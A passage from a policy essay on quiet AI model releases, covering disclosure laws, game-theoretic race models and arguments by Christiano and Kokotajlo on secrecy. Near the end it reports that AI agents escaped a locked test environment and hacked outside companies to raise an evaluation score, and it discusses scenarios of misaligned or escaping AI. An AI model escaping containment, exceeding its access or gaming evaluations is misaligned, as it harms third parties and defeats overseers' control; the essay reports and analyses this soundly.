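The EU's rules are harder to interpret. Under the AI Act, a company can put an AI system into service for its own use, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper concluded that this would bring most internal models in regular use under the Act. But developers must provide the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when they place it on the market, and Kwon and Casper expected regulators to receive mainly a high-level safety framework for models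 that stay internal. If the recital applies fully, developers should arguably have to provide the detailed report for those models too. Kwon and Casper called the key boundaries untested.

When a model reaches the market, the EU's code of practice requires the developer to report how it has used the model, including to develop and oversee other models. Charnock and colleagues cited this provision but noted that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use a company must disclose or make public. Regulators might therefore learn about months of internal use only afterwards, and in general terms.

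The Center for AI Safety reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. A company that never plans a general release would have no date to count back from.

### What a company may still keep quiet

Under the California and New York laws, a large developer does not have to tell the public that an internal model exists, how it scores on any test, how much of the company's computing power it uses, or how long it works without human supervision. The developer's public framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, but the explanation can be general. For a released model, the developer can publish summaries and keep the transcripts and its best scaffolding private.

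A company also has some freedom to decide when a modified model needs a new report, because both states require its framework to explain the criteria but let the company set them. Kwon and Casper gave the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March the system could be much more capable, even though the company had classed each change as too small to report. A company might also be able to avoid a new report on a large gain in a public model by dividing it into several minor versions.

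Employees could reveal what a company hides. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not protect someone in sales or chip design who knew about an undisclosed model, though other laws might.

Anthropic's policy requires more than these laws do. If a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of it. Its regular risk reports also cover all its models, which is how outsiders learned of the internal model it disclosed in August. That model was only "somewhat" more capable than Mythos 5, so without the regular report Anthropic might not have had to mention it. Anthropic can change its policy, as it did in February 2026.

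Charnock and colleagues proposed that companies report how internal models score on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies would also report what share of their internal computing goes to those models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that if a company revealed it had shifted much more computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. They suggested that companies report such figures privately to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Governments would then learn more about companies' internal models, but the public would not.

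## Whether quiet releases slow competitors down

Confidential reporting and quiet releases both rest on the assumption that rivals will hurry less if they know less about a company's progress. Nobody has tested this on real AI companies, and OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 included no numbers. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematical models of what rivals would do if they knew more or less about each other.

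### Rivals who know less may be more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In this model, extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The researchers were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

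A small version with two teams and invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each team has a skill, equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the faster team builds the AI. The chance that the AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gains 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and nothing otherwise.

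| What the teams know | How they choose safety | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | Both choose full safety | 0% |
| Only their own skill | Each chooses half its skill | 33% |
| Both skills | The stronger team chooses its lead in skill, up to 1 | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, do best to choose full safety, because the small gain in their chance of winning from cutting it a little isn't worth the added risk. If each team knows only its own skill, a weak team cuts safety to have some chance of winning. When both skills are public, the weaker team has no reason to keep any safety, since losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The stronger team can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows, so if it leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

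An open release resembles the last row of the table, because both teams learn who is ahead and by how much. If both teams release quietly, the situation resembles the row in which each knows only its own skill, and the average risk falls from 42% to 33%. This is a theoretical case for quiet releases that does not depend on anyone being fooled.

The model depends on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, that the slightly faster team always wins, and that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other with no end point. They also noted that being first isn't always an advantage, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the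 leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to give up safety for it, whatever they know about each other.

### Large leads and small leads

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They compared races in which no state knows any state's capabilities, each state knows only its own, or every state knows everyone's. They also varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. More decisive races were usually more dangerous.

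Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing rivals' capabilities can make states compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. The 42% average in the two-team example combines the same two cases. A team of skill 1.4 facing a team of skill 1.3 runs a 90% risk if both skills are public, but only 30% if each team knows just its own. Against a team of skill 0.2, the same team runs no risk if it knows how far ahead it is, but a 30% risk if it doesn't. Keeping quiet therefore lowers the risk when the teams are close and raises it when one is far ahead.

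Several economic models suggest that rivals react less to a larger lead. Song and Zhao reviewed earlier research on two-stage races, which had found competition most intense when the firms were close. Askell and colleagues drew on similar work to argue that a front-runner in a perpetual race has less incentive to trade safety for speed when the second-place company is further behind. These results conflict with the rule in the invented example, in which rivals react more to every extra month of lead. They are also awkward for the effect-based criterion, which pushes companies hardest towards concealment when their lead is largest.

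The rule and the models probably apply to leads of different sizes. A rival that believes it can catch up has a reason to hurry when it learns of a lead, so the rule is a fair guess for leads of a few months, which are common among the leading American AI companies. It is a poor guess for very large leads, because a rival that learns it is years behind may give up or turn to other products.

Some people fear that a rival far behind will gamble on a dangerous technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) analysed when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. They found that a state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the competitors are only moderately hostile to each other or the state that is behind is not very capable. Under those conditions, there is no gamble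 to prevent by hiding a large lead. Highly hostile competitors can behave differently, and it is unclear how hostile AI companies are in this sense.

### Hidden progress makes a joint slowdown harder to keep

So far, a company that releases quietly has been acting alone. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were discussing slowing down together. According to the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), Amodei called for a joint slowdown that month, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, their paper, examines when profit-seeking firms could keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them.

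In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, which is below full speed. If the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, does not fall as the distance above the threshold grows. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

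Firms are pacing when they stay level with each other and with the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh showed that the outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | If firms see each other's progress at once | If they see it only after a lag L |
|---|---|---|
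| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms cannot keep pacing | Firms cannot keep pacing at any lag |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing are equilibria | Firms can keep pacing only if L is at most L* |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not | Firms can keep pacing at any lag |

The middle row of the lag column also requires the hazard to stay below (1 − g)α at every level of capability. With a lag, joint racing remains possible at every level of hazard, so even the most favourable row doesn't guarantee restraint.

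Openness matters most in the middle row, where a firm keeps to the agreed pace because it expects that cheating would make its rival race. A lag in noticing delays the rival's response, so a firm that secretly races gains 1 − g months of lead for every month it goes unnoticed. It keeps that lead after the rival responds, because the rival can at best match its speed.

The longest tolerable lag, L*, is the one at which cheating pays exactly as much as pacing, or B(L*) = P. P is a firm's payoff from pacing. B(L) is its payoff from racing against a rival that paces until it notices, after a time L, and then races forever. If the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, the payoffs per unit of starting profit are:

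P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part of B(L) is what the cheating firm earns before its rival notices, and the other part is what it earns afterwards.

Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 65% and lowers its rival's by about 36% (α = 0.5 and β = 0.45). Let r be 0.1 a year, and let safety advance at half of full speed. Firms then cannot keep pacing if the hazard is below 2.5% a year, and can keep pacing at any lag if it is above 25%. L* is about three and a half months at a hazard of 3% and about 16 months at 5%, because a higher hazard leaves a cheating firm less expected time to profit from its lead before a disaster.

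At the 3% hazard, the seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release would be too long, but the six weeks between Anthropic's wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement would not. At 5%, both would be short enough. These parameters are invented, and nobody has estimated real ones, but they show that a gap of a few months can matter. A quiet release probably has the same effect as a longer lag. If a company uses a model internally for two months, and rivals take another two months to notice it after a plain launch, the lag is four months, which is too long at the 3% hazard.

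Fudenberg and Koh assume that internal models become dangerous only when a firm deploys them. Many people worry about a developer losing control of a model before release, and the lag result doesn't cover that danger. They also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which no real company does. These simplifications make the figures less reliable but don't obviously weaken the main point that a firm is more tempted to cheat when its rival takes longer to find out.

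In this model, a firm can lose profit by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case in which a firm with a slight lead slows until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit would race immediately.

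### A pause that rivals don't notice

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that can stop developing a technology but can't slow down. They develop at the same speed until each stops for good. The hazard comes from development, so it ends once both have stopped, and the firms continue to profit from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops past a certain limit. At that limit, a little more progress would raise a firm's profit no faster than it raises the firm's risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

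Fudenberg and Koh then delayed the news by a random time. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped but the news hasn't arrived yet. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Even then, equilibria in which both firms stop can still exist.

If delays are short enough, and under some conditions on profits and hazard, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but not immediately. Each firm would rather stop second, because it can advance a little further while its rival stands still, so each waits for the other to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition. It is short because a firm that holds out gains only a small advantage, while both lose from the continuing danger. As the average delay gets shorter, the expected distance the firms go past the limit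 shrinks roughly in proportion.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh calculated how long the average delay can be before endless racing becomes an equilibrium:

longest average delay = (λ − α + β) / (rα)

In their example (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the threshold delay is 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, AI companies learn about each other far sooner than that. But a hazard of 1 a year means about a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing, which gives firms an unusually strong reason to stop. The example suggests that delays of a few months between companies that recognised such a danger would cause a short war of attrition rather than an endless race.

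The result applies directly to a company that habitually says little. If it stops developing, its rivals may see no change, because they had seen very little before. Anthropic avoided this problem by announcing its delay in pre-training instead of just starting late.

But faster news does not always help. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can both stop on an expected date, although they may also race forever. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race forever, because each prefers to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. If news arrives faster still, a firm can stop first and trust a rational rival to follow. A small improvement in openness could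 therefore make things worse between companies that barely trust each other, and only a large one would help.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 participants online through Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

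Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each if the players tied.

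A winner who had played Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither of the main ones. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their scores on a separate test of risk attitude did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers added after seeing these results.

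The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with slightly more Unsafe play from those who were further ahead. Falling behind seems to have made cautious players more likely to choose Unsafe, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

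Players could always see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment tested only visible leads. If falling behind does make cautious players take risks, hiding a lead might remove the temptation, which is some support for quiet releases. But players also tended to return to Safe after their opponent chose Safe, which they could do only because they had seen that choice. Players who could see nothing might have assumed the worst and chosen Unsafe from the beginning. Researchers could test this by running the same game with the players in half the pairs unable to see each other's progress.

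The game also leaves out things that matter to real companies. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players were individuals playing for small sums, with no boards, investors or safety staff to restrain them.

### When rivals find out anyway

Every argument for quiet releases assumes that they keep rivals from learning what the company can do. In the invented example, the quiet company passes because rivals see only 25% of its four-month lead. The company controls its announcement, but not what former employees say in their next jobs or what customers tell its competitors' sales staff.

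Suppose rivals learn 60% of the lead through staff and customers, however quiet the launch is. Their reaction is then 10 × 4 × 0.6 = 24 days rather than 10, so the company fails the criterion even though it paid 75 to keep the launch quiet.

The company can still pass by cutting its lead to one and two-thirds months, since 10 × 1⅔ × 0.6 = 10. It loses about 233 by giving up that much lead and another 40 by hiding the 40% that doesn't leak, for a total of about 273. With real restraint and an open launch, it would lose 300. Leaks therefore remove most of the advantage of hiding and push the company back towards building less, which is what supporters of the criterion wanted.

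Judging a company by its rivals' reactions works only if evaluators learn as much as the rivals do, and they probably don't. If evaluators see 25% of the reaction, they count 6 of the 24 days and give the company a passing grade.

The 60% is invented, and nobody has measured the real share. Competitors' access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and the suspected, unproven leak about Claude to OpenAI are reasons to think it is substantial. Competitors may also spy on each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper about competition between the United States and China, cites analysts who argue that espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

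Leaks can also be inaccurate. Rendall and colleagues observed that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, and that different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. An impressed customer may tell a competitor that a new model is astonishing without giving any test scores. If rivals then conclude that the lead is six months instead of four, and react to all of it, they speed up by 60 days, compared with 40 after an open launch. Publishing its results at least limits how far rivals can overestimate a company.

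A quiet release may still delay rivals from learning about a lead, even when it cannot keep them from finding out. A rival that finds out three months late has three fewer months to respond. When a company is acting alone, the delay might be a small benefit to everyone, if the rival would have used the time to race. Under a joint slowdown, a cheating firm builds its lead during those months.

### Rivals with no speed to spare

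A rival that is already developing as fast as it can won't speed up, however much it learns. Fudenberg and Koh build this into their pacing model by capping speed at 1. The invented rule has no such cap, but it is easy to add one:

reaction in days = the smaller of 10 × lead in months × share seen, and the most days that rivals could save

If rivals could bring their next releases forward by at most eight days, the open launch with a four-month lead would produce a reaction of eight days instead of 40. Every launch would then pass the criterion, so it could not distinguish a reckless company from a careful one. A quiet launch would keep information from the public without slowing competitors down.

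No public measurement shows whether the leading companies were this close to full speed in 2026. They probably had less room to speed up than Google had in 2022, if Buck and Anders are right that companies now hold back finished models for less time. A company short of chips or electricity cannot get much more of either within a few weeks, so a rival's alarming launch may change the company's plans for next year more than its next release.

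But OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks suggest that both companies still had some slack. A company that can choose to wait six weeks could also decide not to, so news that a rival is ahead could lead to the loss of six weeks of safety work, even if no company moves faster than it had before.

Companies can race by cutting safety as well as by working faster. Even a company whose engineers and chips are fully occupied can shorten its testing or move chips from safety research to training, and evaluators who watch only release dates would miss such cuts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams respond to rivals entirely by giving up safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot do this, because the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever they choose.

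The effect of a quiet release also depends on why a rival is moving at full speed. A company limited by its chip supply will keep the same speed whatever its competitors do, but one that races because it expects the others never to slow down might slow down if it saw them do so. *Racing to Ruin* begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support pausing, provided that all his rivals did the same. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Executives risk little by saying such things. If they were sincere, their companies were racing partly because of what they expected from each other, and staying quiet would deprive them of evidence that could change those expectations.

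The table combines these conditions. "Tight" means rivals learn little beyond what the company announces, and "leaky" means they learn most of the rest anyway. The entries on mutual restraint rest mainly on Fudenberg and Koh's results. Those on a company acting alone rest on the simpler race models and the invented example, and are less certain.

| Who is holding back | Rivals' speed | Effect of quiet if secrecy is tight | Effect of quiet if secrecy is leaky |
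|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Can still increase | Probably slows rivals when the lead is small; may do harm when it is very large | Slows rivals little, and may hide their reaction from evaluators |
| One company | Already near full | Does not change rivals' speed, but may stop them cutting safety | Changes almost nothing except what the public knows |
| Several, by agreement | Can still increase | Makes cheating more attractive, unless the hazard is so high that firms pace anyway | Does less harm, because leaks expose cheating sooner |
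| Several, trying to agree | Already near full | Makes it hard to start a slowdown, because nobody can see who has slowed | Leaks may help a slowdown start, though partial news can hinder firms that barely trust each other |

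## What the public and governments lose when releases are quiet

A quiet release usually leaves officials, independent researchers and the public knowing less about what AI can do, whether or not it slows the company's rivals. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both fear that very capable AI could escape human control, have argued that this loss matters more than whatever time a company gains by keeping its rivals uninformed.

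### Christiano's case for sharing results

In 2023 ARC Evals asked Christiano why he wanted it to publish more of its work on AI agents. Speaking only for himself, he answered in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that testers should publish their tasks, their results and their observations of what agents do well and badly, even if this brought more investment into AI.

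Christiano argued mainly that people who underestimate AI systems prepare badly for them. A developer that underrates its own models will spend too little on guarding them, since the right level of security depends on the harm a stolen model could do. Even a cautious developer can wrongly assume, for instance, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano expected governments to react mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, unless a serious accident came first. He also thought that clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend.

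He accepted that the same information can speed up AI. People who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more, and researchers who see where models fail may improve them faster. But he expected the effect to be small. The keenest developers were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power and trained scientists, so extra enthusiasm would add little. They also knew language models well, so published results mostly taught people outside the field. Researchers often found useful techniques on their own, too. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it could write out its reasoning before answering.

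Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times larger than the costs of acceleration. He presented no data for this and said the essay was not a complete or convincing argument. He had also helped to set up ARC Evals, and he acknowledged that it might look suspicious for all his arguments to point the same way, but said he had supported the group because he already believed those arguments.

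The invented example illustrates his claim about who learns most. Suppose, as before, that staff and customers leak 60% of a company's four-month lead to rivals, and that officials learn of 20% of it and the public 5%. If the company launches openly, everyone learns all of it. Compared with a quiet release, rivals learn 40 percentage points more, officials 80 and the public 95. Rivals speed up by 40 days instead of 24, so informing officials and the public speeds rivals up by 16 more days.

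### What a day of acceleration costs

Christiano did not think that a day of acceleration costs a full day. If developers make easy improvements early, fewer remain for later, when more money will be available and developers would have made them quickly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers could study failures more like the ones they fear and governments would be readier to act. In units of a present day:

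cost of one day's acceleration = 1 − (share returned × value of a later day)

His figures give a net loss of 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0. He said he was sympathetic to estimates of the returned share from 0 to 0.9, which give very different results.

| Share returned later | Cost if a later day is worth 2 | Cost if a later day is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 1 day |
| 0.25 | 0.5 days | 0.75 days |
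| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 days |
| 0.75 | −0.5 days | 0.25 days |
| 0.9 | −0.8 days | 0.1 days |

Acceleration now has a net benefit if the time it gains later is worth more than the time it uses up. Christiano thought one later day might be worth much more than two present days. If so, losing a day now and getting half a day back later would be a gain.

The half-day estimate applied only to agents, where he thought low investment had left many easy improvements. Across all AI progress, he noted, the returned share must average zero, because speeding everything up by a day brings the result exactly a day closer. He expected the share to be negative in areas that already attract heavy investment. If it were −0.25, a day of acceleration would lose 1.5 days.

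If sharing had no costs, the ratio of its benefits to its costs would also be infinite, so Christiano must have allowed for less favourable cases than his central figures when he put the ratio at 5 to 10.

### If "later" has already arrived

By 2026 some people thought the more valuable period for slowing down had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* likewise judged that even a six-month pause would now provide a lot of breathing room.

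If they are right, a day lost in 2026 is worth as much as a day returned afterwards, and the right-hand column of the table applies. Under Christiano's half-day estimate, the 16 days in the invented example would mean a loss of eight days.

His original calculation could still hold if the value of a day for policy work doubles several more times, as he expected. Then 2026 could be "later" than 2023 and still early compared with 2028. But as the Astral Codex Ten post pointed out, the prospect of better AI next year is always a reason to wait another year, and at some point it will be too late.

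The returned share has probably fallen too. Christiano put it high for agents because he thought few people were investing in them, which was no longer true by 2026. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If so, an early improvement may make later ones come sooner instead of leaving fewer to be made. Christiano knew of this argument in 2023 and rejected it, partly because he thought the previous ten years were evidence against it.

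If none of the lost time is regained and later days are worth no more than earlier ones, the 16 days of acceleration cost a full 16 days. If Christiano's benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 to 10 assumed that each day of acceleration cost a quarter of a day, then at a full day each the benefits would be only 1.25 to 2.5 times the costs. That still favours sharing, but the margin is too small to rely on when the ratio is a wild guess. The benefits may also have changed, since Christiano thought information mattered most in the years just after 2023 and that dangerous abilities would later become clear anyway. Internal models are the most likely exception to this, because outsiders cannot see them.

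Another part of Christiano's case has held up less well. He thought faster progress on agents might be good for safety, because agents work in steps that people can read and would avoid any step that people found unacceptable. He also thought agents might become as useful as humans before they showed any serious reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to get a better score on a test. Christiano's guess of 5 to 10 did not rely on this point about agents, so the incident does not undermine his general argument.

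### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned with who makes the decisions when outsiders know nothing. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defined AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected the first company to build it to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research and build something more powerful. He thought its leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder to catch up. Someone applying the effect-based criterion would count the last of these as a good reason for secrecy.

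Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected the company to tell the White House, because a president who was already involved would see a whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them could leak.

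He thought the most likely result was a very powerful AI whose aims differed from what its makers intended, while the people in charge believed nothing was wrong. If the AI turned out to be trustworthy, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might misuse that power, for example by asking the AI how to avoid trial for earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability about three to nine months after first having it. The gaps of seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1 roughly fit that range (see "Capability results kept from the public"). He predicted that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer. The gap does more harm the faster capabilities grow during it. A six-month gap might leave the public one model behind during ordinary progress, but could leave it unaware of a different kind of system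 if research is automated.

He had once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out even if the American public did not. He noted that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. This kind of secrecy works best against people without spies, including most of those with a democratic right to object.

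Kokotajlo proposed that the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people making the decisions, while companies kept the model weights, the files that contain the trained model, away from terrorists. Companies would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He thought these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking whether the systems were safe. He was unsure about the details and more confident in the general argument.

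### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

A commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so rivals could learn a great deal from disclosure. They would learn which research directions were paying off, find it easier to raise very large sums, and perhaps train their own models on answers from the leader's model. The commenter suspected that the disagreement might come down to how much disclosure would speed rivals up.

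Another participant replied that these were good reasons for one company not to disclose alone, but that a rule binding every company should be judged differently. That judgment would depend on whether American companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind, and whether that outweighs the benefits of informing more people. The participant also thought that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, but that the public did not and, without a credible source, could dismiss any report as hype.

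The objector agreed that safety spending would probably rise if companies were more open, but still worried that the companies that guard information best may also take safety most seriously. A disclosure rule might then take more from careful companies than from reckless ones. The objector also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse. The two sides disagreed about the size of the speed-up, but neither estimated it in days.

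Another commenter doubted that a company nine months ahead would have much to hide, since anyone could guess that its models had better memory, stayed on task longer and made fewer errors. A rival's engineers could use that guess, but it would not help an official decide whether a particular model needs testing before next month.

### Governments after ChatGPT

Governments did much more about AI in the year after ChatGPT's launch than in the year before it. The US Senate questioned Altman in May 2023 and Amodei in July. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

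ChatGPT was only modestly better than models already on sale, so the reaction to it looks like a response to attention more than to a jump in ability. But within four months OpenAI released GPT-4, which was a jump in ability, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared soon afterwards. ChatGPT also did not prompt the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, although legislators expanded the act's rules for general-purpose models during 2023.

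Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of capability evidence, because Anthropic published detailed results while keeping the model from the public. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic had until then mostly asked for transparency rules, because it thought the risks were too unclear for anything more precise. In June 2026 Amodei cited the experience with Mythos Preview when he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block dangerous models. This shows how a company can use published results to argue for regulation. It does not show that publication persuades people, because Anthropic would have known what its model could do without publishing anything.

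### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned what some AI agents could do from an attack the agents had carried out. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions while the company investigated.

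On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, which called for embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination.

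This order of events suggests that disclosure changed people's minds but does not prove it. The best evidence that it did is what two chief executives said about themselves. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Amodei said it was one of two things that had convinced him to call for slower progress. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason, the faster progress since the summer, was visible to him inside Anthropic and would have applied even if nobody had disclosed the attack.

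The employees' statement is harder to attribute. It began with the companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack only a week earlier, which is little time to collect more than 1,200 signatures from employees of competing companies, so the organisers may well have started before then. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* linked the two by arguing that the attack had demonstrated the risks that worried the signers, but this is the newsletter's interpretation. Even people following events closely could get the order wrong. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded that September, the writer Jasmine Sun placed the statement before the Hugging Face attack.

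Sun's account also suggests other causes. In mid-August, she recalled, people knew about the attack but it was not yet a huge story, while many were furious about data centres. That anger then merged with fear of misaligned agents, as later reports showed that the attack was much worse than people had thought. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly, which spread the warning to people who do not normally follow AI. All this happened within two months, so nobody can say how much of the change came from any one cause.

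In 2023, Christiano wrote that information about capabilities would be an extremely important driver of policy unless major accidents occurred. The attack was roughly such an accident, and it seems to have changed more minds than published test scores had. That weakens the case for relying on system cards alone to alert people. Companies would also have to disclose incidents, and the company responsible for this one was not the first to speak about it.

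Governments moved less than the companies did. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's appeal a "Cold War playbook". At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay proposing legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposals included compulsory risk assessments and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

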